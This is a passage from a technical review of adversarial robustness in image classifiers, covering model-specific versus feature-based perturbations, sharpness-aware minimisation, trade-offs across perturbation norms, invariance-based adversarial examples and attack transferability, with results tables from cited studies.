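These percentages are shares of the successful attacks, and at 1/255 most attacks fail. As a share of all test images, model-specific attacks rise from roughly 22% at 1/255 to 38% at 3/255, then fall to 14% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

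Perturbations that hardly transfer between networks must still exist at 8/255, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. When Crawford and colleagues ran Nakkiran's attack at 16/255, the attacked network still gave 98.1% of the images the attacker's label, though the images hardly transferred to other networks. The budget does change the kind of perturbation that ordinary PGD produces. PGD keeps raising the network's confidence in the target class after the label flips, until it runs out of steps. With a larger budget, it adds more of the patterns that all the networks use, even where exploiting a small fault would have been enough to flip the label. Crawford and colleagues likewise conclude that gradient-based attacks favour features of the data, and they suggest this is because predictive features do most to shape the loss during training.

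At 5/255, 42.8% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network scored below 0.10, compared with 14.5% for the standard network. But few attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded. At 3/255, its accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 83.2%, so all attacks together, including model-specific ones, broke about 5% of the images.

Crawford and colleagues also estimated how large a perturbation has to be before it changes data features. Their attack took its gradients from the companion networks and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network under test. The average ℓ∞ size was 0.013 (about 3/255) for the standard network and 0.051 (about 13/255) for the adversarially trained one. These sizes are consistent with the table, where model-specific attacks make up a large share of the successful attacks on each network at budgets below that network's average size,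 and a small share at budgets well above it. Whether a perturbation is too small to change data features therefore depends on the network.

### Training for flatness

Model-specific examples that revert to their true label after a slight rotation or crop must lie in narrow regions. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose steeply on all sides of a model-specific example. Around examples that change data features, the loss was about as flat as around natural images. This suggested training for flatness to see which kind of example disappears.

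Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that does roughly this. Adversarial training perturbs the input while SAM perturbs the weights:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v, x, y) ]

Each training step finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss under that change. This produces a network whose loss changes little when its weights change slightly. Researchers developed the method to improve ordinary accuracy.

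With SAM, the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255 and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. But the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change data features stayed at 0.013. The average ℓ2 perturbation also stayed the same with SAM, at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. On SVHN, the average ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.021 with ordinary training, 0.019 with SAM and 0.045 with adversarial training.

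Combining these shares with robust accuracy gives a rough estimate of the percentage of all test images affected by each kind of failure. The estimates are slightly too high because they include images that the network gets wrong without any attack.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training, score below 0.10 | Ordinary training, score above 0.10 | SAM, score below 0.10 | SAM, score above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
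| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 38 | 58 | 15 | 78 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 18 | 34 | 0 | 36 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 18 | 65 | 0 | 71 |

On SVHN at 3/255, SAM removed one kind of failure and left the other unchanged, as one would expect if they have different causes. The CIFAR-10 result at 3/255 is less clear. Most of the images that were no longer vulnerable to a model-specific attack were vulnerable to one that also affected the companion models, and robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%.

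Zhang, He and colleagues had already found that SAM helps against attacks, but they explained it differently. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024), they argued that SAM, like adversarial training, makes a network rely more on robust features. SAM raised robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.13), and ordinary accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training reached 52.4% to 57.5% robust accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy fell to between 58.3% and 64.2%.

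Zhang and colleagues base their argument partly on a simple classification task with one robust feature and n weak features. Each weak feature averages +η in one class and −η in the other. In a linear classifier, adversarial training with budget ε multiplies the weight of the robust feature relative to the weak ones by η/(η − ε), while SAM with a small weight perturbation ε multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3. If η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the ratio and SAM raises it by about 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues note that SAM needs a much larger perturbation to have the same effect. Their formula is therefore compatible with Crawford and colleagues' finding that SAM has no measurable effect on how robust the features are.

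### How far the score can be trusted

The SAM experiment is the best evidence so far that the two kinds of failure respond to different interventions, but it has several weaknesses.

The score counts a perturbation as a data feature if it affects networks with the same design and training data. Such networks could share a fault that predicts nothing about new images, and the score would count that too. This is a particular problem for the SAM result, because the SAM-trained network was compared with others also trained with SAM. If SAM makes networks from different starting weights more alike, some faults become common to all of them and score higher without going away. On SVHN at 3/255, robust accuracy rose from 47.7% to 64.0%, which shows that some failures did go away. On CIFAR-10 at 3/255, robust accuracy barely improved, so it is hard to rule out that many failures were only reclassified.

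The score also doesn't depend on which class the companions switch to. If an attacker aims for "cat" and the companions switch to "frog", the score may still be close to 1, even though the perturbation added nothing they classify as a cat.

Crawford and colleagues say the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum, so any threshold between them is a convention. At a perturbation budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, 23.1% of successful attacks score below 0.01 and 64.3% score below 0.10. They expect the method to fail where results vary widely between training runs. They tested only one convolutional design on each of two data sets of small images, so the budgets at which attacks shift from one kind to the other could be quite different for large photographs.

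The link to sharpness is also indirect, because "sharp" means different things in this literature. SAM flattens the loss as a function of the weights, whereas the pits around model-specific examples are in the space of images. In an earlier study, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that adversarially trained networks whose loss was flatter in the weights kept more of their robustness on new images, but this is a correlation.

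In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched image space for the decision boundary nearest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one at right angles to that direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and random directions between the ones they had found usually led to a boundary about as close. So the examples found by searching for the smallest perturbation belong to broad regions, unlike the narrow pits around model-specific examples.

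Paiton and colleagues also found that decision boundaries near adversarial examples curve more than those between two test images, and that adversarial training both flattens the boundaries and moves them farther from the images. Changing the network's design or its test accuracy had much less effect. Because adversarial training changed distance and curvature together, we can't tell from their results whether curvature by itself causes any vulnerability.

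The opposite intervention, removing non-robust features while leaving model-specific faults in place, would strengthen the case for distinct causes. The filtered training images of Ilyas and colleagues might provide this test, since they were meant to contain only robust features. Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on such images. It had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. If model-specific faults explained the shortfall, most successful attacks at 8/255 should have had low scores, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10.

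They conclude that non-robust features had come back, because images generated from this network's internal responses resembled those from an ordinarily trained network more than those from a robust one. They attribute this to robust patterns being partly made up of non-robust ones, which a network trained in the ordinary way is free to pick out again. So the filtered data do not provide the missing half of the test.

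### Comparing budgets across norms

All the shares above are for ℓ∞ attacks. The same numerical budget allows different perturbations in another norm, which can make a perturbation look like a different kind of failure.

On CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and common budgets of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1 allow three different sets of perturbations, none of which contains another. A perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, and an ℓ1 size of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. An attacker with the ℓ1 budget can change twelve values from 0 to 1, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 3.5.

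This depends on the attack budgets, though. *S2O* (2026), a method that adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to adversarial training, uses two sets of budgets for CIFAR-10. The first is 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, and the second is 2/255, 0.5 and 12. A change of 2/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of only 0.43, so a network that withstands every ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 also withstands every ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255. The second set therefore covers three norms but imposes only two separate requirements, those for ℓ2 and ℓ1.

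### Why robustness to one norm can fail for another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to perturbations bounded in one norm can rule out robustness to those bounded in another. Their task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The input contains one strong value x₀, which equals y most of the time, and d weak values that are normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Because η shrinks as 1/√d, each weak value carries little information about y, but their sum is informative.

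With d = 10,000 weak values and η = 0.02, for example, the sum of the weak values has the right sign 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves each weak value by 0.04 makes them all favor the other class on average, but the same budget barely changes x₀. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1 but can change the sum, which averages 200, by at most 2. So a classifier that uses only x₀ resists the ℓ∞ attack and fails against the ℓ1 attack, and a classifier that uses only the weak values does the reverse.

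No classifier can avoid this. The ℓ∞ attack flips the weak values of a class +1 input, so its strong value points to +1 and its weak values point to −1. The ℓ1 attack flips the strong value of a class −1 input, which produces the same pattern. The two attacked inputs follow exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks must therefore add up to 100%, and on average it does no better than chance.

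Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same thing for rotations and small shifts of an image. An attacker who can move the strong value to any of N positions can hide it among the weak ones. Any classifier's error, averaged over this attack and the ℓ∞ attack, is then at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. Tramèr and Boneh note that their task is much simpler than classifying real data, so the proof does not show that the same trade-off exists for photographs.

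Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show a milder version of it. They trained wide ResNets against an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8), or both, and counted an image as correct under the "union" only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

| Trained against | Unattacked accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
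| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness to one type of perturbation carries over unevenly to others. Training against ℓ1 gave most of the protection against ℓ∞ that direct training gives, but training against ℓ∞ gave little against ℓ1. When an attacker could use either type, networks trained against both were about 5 points less accurate than the 66.2% that would be possible if there were no trade-off. These networks classified their training data perfectly, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that they memorise more because they cannot learn features that resist both attacks.

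Rotations and shifts had even less in common with ℓ∞ attacks. A network trained to resist rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels classified about 83% of images correctly under those changes and 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ∞-trained network classified about 9% correctly under rotations and shifts, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network. A network trained against both types classified 65.7% correctly when the attacker could use either.

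A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), suggested that these accuracies might be too high, on the grounds that Tramèr and Boneh did not mention restarting their attacks from several random points. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper does specify 20 restarts for the gradient-based ℓp attacks on CIFAR-10.

"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" reports that a network trained on MNIST can resist ℓ∞ attacks with a trick that does not help against attacks in other norms. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, with a value of exactly 0. The ℓ∞-trained network learned first-layer filters that respond only when a pixel exceeds 0.3, the most that any pixel could change in its training attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker with that limit can never push a black pixel over the threshold, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels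 far past it. The network's accuracy was 91.1% under ℓ∞ attacks but 12.1% under ℓ1 and 11.3% under ℓ2, about the same as for a network with no defence.

Thresholding also hid the weakness from gradient-based attacks. The filters' gradient is zero below the threshold, so it gives PGD no information about which pixels to change. The network's accuracy was 78.1% under ℓ2 PGD but only 14.0% under an attack that uses just the network's answers. Training against all three norms with gradient-based attacks also made the network look more robust than it was, and left only about half the images safe from all three.

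### What newer defences have changed

Researchers have since built defences against several norms at once, with modest gains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a defence that combines several networks and decides how to use them for each input. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, its accuracy under the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks is 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. Its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks alone is 28.40%, so it misclassifies more than a third of the images it gets right under the ℓ1 attack when they face the other two. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy under the union is 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%.

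Not all union robustness figures are comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracy, so a network with 50% accuracy in one norm and 10% in the other scores 30%, even though it can classify at most 10% of images correctly under both attacks.

Models are often much less robust in the worst case than on average. Talluri's *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. Talluri is an independent researcher and the sole author, and other groups would need to repeat the measurement before we could rely on it heavily. Talluri also describes MultiRobustBench (Dai and colleagues, 2023), which tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Against the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below chance. This shows that defences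 built for known attacks do not protect against unforeseen ones, though we cannot learn from benchmark scores why each attack works.

### Different causes or different constraints?

The failure of robustness to generalise across norms does not by itself show that attacks in different norms exploit different causes. In Tramèr and Boneh's task, both attacks work because the classifier relies on a predictive pattern that the attacker can reverse, though the pattern depends on the norm. The strong value x₀ is a robust feature under the ℓ∞ budget and a non-robust one under the ℓ1 budget, because non-robust features are defined relative to a budget. Adversarial training against one norm therefore removes the network's reliance on some reversible patterns, but the network can still rely on others.

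Some of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results support a shared cause of vulnerability to different ℓp attacks. If the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks on the jointly trained network succeeded independently of each other, the network would classify about 45% of images correctly under both. It classified 61.1% correctly, close to the most that the separate accuracies allow. When the less successful attack worked on an image, the other nearly always did too. However, Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images may simply be easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

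They also tried mixing attacks, spending part of the budget on one type and the rest on another. For a linear classifier, the damage from a mixture of two ℓp perturbations is a weighted average of the damage each would do at full strength, so the mixture can never do more damage than the stronger of the two. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, as one would expect if the network is almost linear near each image.

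Spatial changes fit this pattern less well. Mixing rotations and shifts with ℓ∞ noise lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Training against one type barely improved robustness to the other. These results make a separate cause more plausible for spatial attacks than for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. They don't establish one, because in the artificial task a shift also works by disrupting a pattern that predicts the label, and a small ℓ∞ budget doesn't allow moving a pattern.

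To settle this, researchers would have to change a suspected cause and check whether all types of attack weaken together. Training with SAM is an obvious change to try. If it protects against model-specific ℓ∞ attacks but not against rotations, at least part of the ℓ∞ vulnerability has a cause that the vulnerability to rotations doesn't share. Crawford and colleagues scored only ℓ∞ attacks, so their results don't show how many successful ℓ1 attacks or rotations are model-specific.

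## What happens when a small change alters the true label but not the prediction?

All the robust accuracies quoted so far rest on the assumption that a perturbation within the budget leaves the true label unchanged. If a small perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a model counts as robust for wrongly answering "3" and as fooled for correctly answering "5".

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to inputs whose true label has changed while the model's prediction has not, and called them invariance-based adversarial examples. Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, whose input can be recovered from its final values. Only 1,000 of those values, one score for each ImageNet class, determine the prediction. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining values from another and ran the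 network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient-based search found the same weakness in ResNet-152, an ordinary network.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes this failure to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label and gives it no reason to use the rest. The paper tests this by adding one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that indicates its class, and leaving the pixel out at test time. An ordinary ResNet then misclassified 73.8% of the digits and an invertible network 57.1%. A modified loss, which penalises class information in the values not used for the decision, reduced the invertible network's error to 34.7%. The training objective is therefore part of the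 cause, but changing it left about a third of the digits misclassified.

### Two definitions and an oracle

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, gave this failure a budget and set it beside the familiar one. Their definitions use a labelling oracle O, which returns the label that people would give an input, or ⊥ if they would recognise no class in it. For an input x that the model f classifies correctly, and an altered input x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε:

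sensitivity-based: f(x*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that O(x*) = O(x)

invariance-based: f(x*) = f(x), while O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥

If the assumption in the sensitivity definition holds for every perturbation within the budget, no invariance-based example can exist there.

Without a limit on the size of the change, the two definitions cover the same errors, as Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out in 2018. For example, a 5 that the model calls a 3 has the same true label as a correctly classified 5 but a different prediction, and the same prediction as a correctly classified 3 but a different true label. An unbounded invariance attack on a 3 is also trivial, because the attacker can substitute any unaltered digit that the model mistakes for a 3. The two failures differ only when the attacker has to stay close to a particular starting image.

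### Why one budget cannot suit every change

For each input x with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

Suppose that the nearest picture of a 5 to some handwritten 3 is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.35, and that the same 3 moved slightly to the left is at a distance of 0.9. A model that gives one answer everywhere within 0.4 of the 3 must be wrong about the 5. A model trained to be robust only up to 0.35 may be right about the 5, but its training did not protect it from a mistake on the shifted 3. This conflict arises whenever some image of another class is closer in the norm than some image of the same class, which is very common with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and random noise of that size is barely visible.

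Robustness beyond ε*(x) makes an error certain, while robustness up to ε*(x) only leaves errors possible. The argument therefore proves that training for constant predictions within a fixed distance cannot guarantee resistance to both kinds of attack. It does not prove that resisting one kind must reduce resistance to the other, since a perfect classifier resists both.

Finding a distance measure that avoids this problem is exactly as hard as solving the classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of a different class. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every input correctly by keeping one example per class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define an aligned distance as 0 between two inputs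 with the same label and 1 otherwise.

But alignment in this sense is more than a defender needs, because it requires every picture of a dog to be closer to every other picture of a dog than to any picture of a cat. For a budget to be safe, only the immediate surroundings of each image need to share its label. The proof does not rule out distances that are imperfect but much better than ℓp norms.

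Adversarial training with a modest perturbation budget ε can also do only limited damage. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves this for two-class problems, with no restriction on the form of the classifier. The robust classifier's boundary stays within a distance of order √ε of the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier, or of order ε if that boundary is regular enough. In the √ε case, cutting the budget to a quarter halves the bound. However, the proof compares the robust classifier with the best classifier for the data distribution, and people can also label inputs that the data never contain.

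### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only vision data set on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. Their automated attack applies small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to training digits of other classes, then finds the one closest to a given test digit. The ℓ∞ version moves every pixel of the test digit towards that digit as far as the perturbation limit allows. The ℓ0 version groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and tries to keep only the clusters that matter. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

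Forty people viewed the altered images, mixed half and half with unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. The automated ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 21% of images at a budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. Hand-made images succeeded 26% and 88% of the time at the same budgets. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55% of images, and the successful attacks changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

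The table compares each model's standard robust accuracy with how often it gave the new label on automatically generated ℓ∞ examples that people labelled differently from the originals. Binary-ABS is a defence by Schott and colleagues.

| Model | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agrees with people, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agrees with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
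| Trained with ℓ∞ PGD, budget 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Trained with ℓ2 PGD, budget 2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The samples are small. Only 21 automated examples succeeded at the 0.3 budget, so the undefended network's 33% represents seven images. Still, all the defended models did worse than the undefended one at both budgets and in the ℓ0 test.

A model by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) has a mathematical certificate that, on at least 87% of test digits, no ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4 can change its correct answer. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original test label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where people now see a different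 digit. A model that never changed its answer would be expected to have the same agreement rates, because people kept the original label on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on invariance-based examples. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary network did. The tendency to ignore real changes also persisted at larger perturbations than the protection against PGD did. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against PGD at 0.3, but it was more vulnerable than an ordinary network to invariance attacks at 0.3 and above.

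Surprisingly, such a network can still be accurate on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly robust features, which predict the label in the data set even after large perturbations but have little to do with what makes a digit a 3. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, where every digit is centred and straightened, but poorly across all the pictures people would call an 8.

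Their artificial task has one value x₁, equal to +1/2 or −1/2, that defines the true label. A second value x₂, equal to +1 or −1, matches the label only slightly more often than chance in the wider world but almost always in the cleaned-up data. Many other values are each weakly correlated with the label. A classifier that uses only x₂ keeps its prediction under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, but a change of just over 1/2 to x₁ reverses the true label without changing that prediction. The most accurate classifier for the data also uses the weakly correlated values, and tiny perturbations can change its prediction while the true label stays the same.

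In this task, randomising everything except x₁ during training would fix both problems. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues approximated this by rotating and shifting each digit before adding PGD noise. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but still did worse than an ordinary network at large perturbation budgets. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when a network trains on both kinds of example at once, and worse results when it trains on one and then the other. It also found that the earlier attack algorithm assigned wrong labels, and used human labels instead.

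### Does it happen at the standard CIFAR-10 budget?

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is far larger than the 8/255, or about 0.03, usually used for colour images. Tramèr and colleagues could cite a study by Sharif and colleagues (2018) in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, but they had no such evidence for 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the 8/255 budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* because they wanted to know why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled just above 70% when ordinary accuracy was close to 100%.

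They adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators. They measured each generator's quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match. Then they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and E the loss that remains when both are unlimited. With perfect synthetic data, A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights. A second fit, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, converts loss to accuracy and gives a ceiling of 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%. Poorer data raise E. For the best generator in the study, with an FID of 1.65, the same formulas give a ceiling of about 84%.

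The formula was useful at the scales Bartoldson and colleagues could test. They used it to show that earlier researchers had trained networks too large for their data, and to reach 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. The 90% figure extrapolates much further. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰. An alternative formula they fitted to the same experiments gives E = 0.52, which converts in the same way to a ceiling of about 87%.

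Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the remaining errors came from the networks or from the images. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it also got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled all the attacked versions and rated their confidence, and the three people also labelled the originals. Human accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the others, the attack had left no clear object.

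If people got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The match with the formula's 90% is suggestive, but I would not rely on it.

The raters were three people from the team that ran the study. They got roughly a tenth of the unattacked originals wrong, which accounts for around 3 of the 9.5 points they lost. The attack was aimed at one network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would do against images designed to fool them.

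The 727 invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures. The attack caused about 2,000 of those failures, since the network had already misclassified the rest. At most 727 of the 2,000 are invalid, so label changes explain at most about 36% of the vulnerability that remains at this budget. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

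In an invariance-based example, the network keeps the answer that was correct for the original image, even though the true label has changed. The invalid images don't strictly fit this definition, because the network's answer on all of them differed from the original label. When people agreed with the network, the network was right but the benchmark counted it as wrong. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) avoids this confusion by sorting the images within a budget only by whether the oracle's label changes, regardless of any model's prediction. By that criterion, Bartoldson and colleagues showed that a budget of 8/255 is enough to change the label of some CIFAR-10 images. A network with 100% robust accuracy at that budget would have to get those images wrong.

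Other researchers have provided little evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that perturbations generated using adversarially trained networks fool people more easily. This may be why the problem attracted little notice while networks were weak. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within 8/255 on CIFAR-100 that turned a house into a road and a sea into a mountain, for both people and the model. The paper calls its robustness measurements preliminary and presents these images as observations, without counting how often labels change.

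### Opposite failures or one cause?

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same model can overreact to some small changes and ignore others that alter the true label. A model that gives the same answer to every input has only the second failure, since it is perfectly robust in the usual sense but ignores every real change. A linear model can have both, responding too strongly in one direction and not at all in another, because the size of its strongest response doesn't limit how small its weakest can be. The MNIST network trained against ℓ2 attacks also failed both ways at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, with 1% robust accuracy and 5% agreement with people.

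Jacobsen and colleagues also returned to the task of classifying points on two concentric spheres, using a classifier that computes a point's length from only 490 of its 500 coordinates. An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until more of its length lies in the ten unused coordinates. The classifier then underestimates its length and predicts "inner", which is a sensitivity failure. An attacker can also start from the inner sphere and add length in the unused coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still predicts "inner", which is an invariance failure. Each attack fails when it starts from the other sphere, and Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of example may have different causes. But here a single defect causes both, and using all 500 coordinates would remove both.

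The artificial task of Tramèr and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Both failures come from values that predict the label in the data but do not define it. One comes from faint values that a small perturbation can reverse, and the other from a strong value that it cannot. Adversarial training stops a network from using the faint values but not the strong one, which would explain why it reduces one failure and increases the other. On this evidence, reliance on features that people do not use is a plausible shared cause, and adversarial training removes only part of that reliance.

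The direction of the effect also depends on how one measures invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues found it easy to get ordinary networks to give nearly identical scores to images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks rarely did this. Adversarial training can therefore make the scores more responsive to content while making the predicted label less responsive to small changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones that leave the label the same.

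Almost all the direct evidence that adversarial training increases invariance failures comes from MNIST, where the pixels are nearly black or white and the perturbation budgets are about ten times the usual ones for colour images. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict on other data sets once networks there become robust enough. Bartoldson and colleagues could not have detected it, because they showed people only the images that the network misclassified under attack, and invariance failures would be among the images it appeared to classify correctly. A direct test would have people try to change the true class of CIFAR-10 images by hand within 8/255, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, and check whether the most robust networks' predictions change too.

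## What does it show that attacks transfer between models?

A perturbation that exploits a chance feature of one trained network should fail against other networks, while one that exploits a pattern in the data should fool every model that has learned the pattern. Testing an attack on a second model therefore gives some evidence about why the attack works. Several other explanations also predict transfer, but each predicts it between different sets of models.

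| Explanation | Attacks should transfer between | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Models that have learned the same patterns | Attacks that transfer but teach a new network nothing about real images |
| Faults of one trained network | No models | Frequent transfer |
| Local linearity | Models with similar gradients | Transfer between models with unrelated gradients |
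| Memorised wrong labels | Models trained on the same mislabelled images | Transfer between models trained on separate images |
| Superposition | Models in which the same concepts overlap | Transfer between models with unrelated overlaps |
| Concentration of measure | No prediction, since every model has errors nearby but they need not be the same errors | None |

What transfer shows also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. Weakening the evidence for the true class can be enough for an untargeted attack, so it can transfer even if the two models don't associate any of the same patterns with the wrong class. If an attack makes a model label a dog "cat" by adding patterns that real cats have, other models should answer "cat" too.

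### Wrong answers transfer more easily than chosen ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, selected 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly. Three were ResNets of different depths, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had different designs. Liu and colleagues measured each perturbation by its root mean square, roughly the typical change per colour value on the 255-step brightness scale.

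Untargeted attacks computed on one network, with a typical change of about 23 steps, cut the accuracy of the other four networks to between 5% and 39%. Random noise transferred far less well. Targeted attacks of about the same size always worked on the network they were computed on, but the other networks gave the attacker's label for at most 4% of the images.

These perturbations are large, since an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a root mean square change of at most 8 steps. Liu and colleagues could fool a network with a typical change of less than 2 steps, but those attacks transferred poorly. This agrees with Crawford and colleagues' finding that PGD mostly exploits model-specific faults when the budget is small.

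Liu and colleagues then made images to fool four networks at once and tested them on a fifth. With a typical change of about 30 steps, GoogLeNet gave the attacker's chosen label for 11% of images when it was the fifth network, VGG-16 for 24%, and the ResNets for 38% to 46%. The ResNet figures are probably higher because the four attacked networks included the other two ResNets. Untargeted attacks on four networks left the fifth with at most 6% accuracy, with a smaller typical change of about 17 steps.

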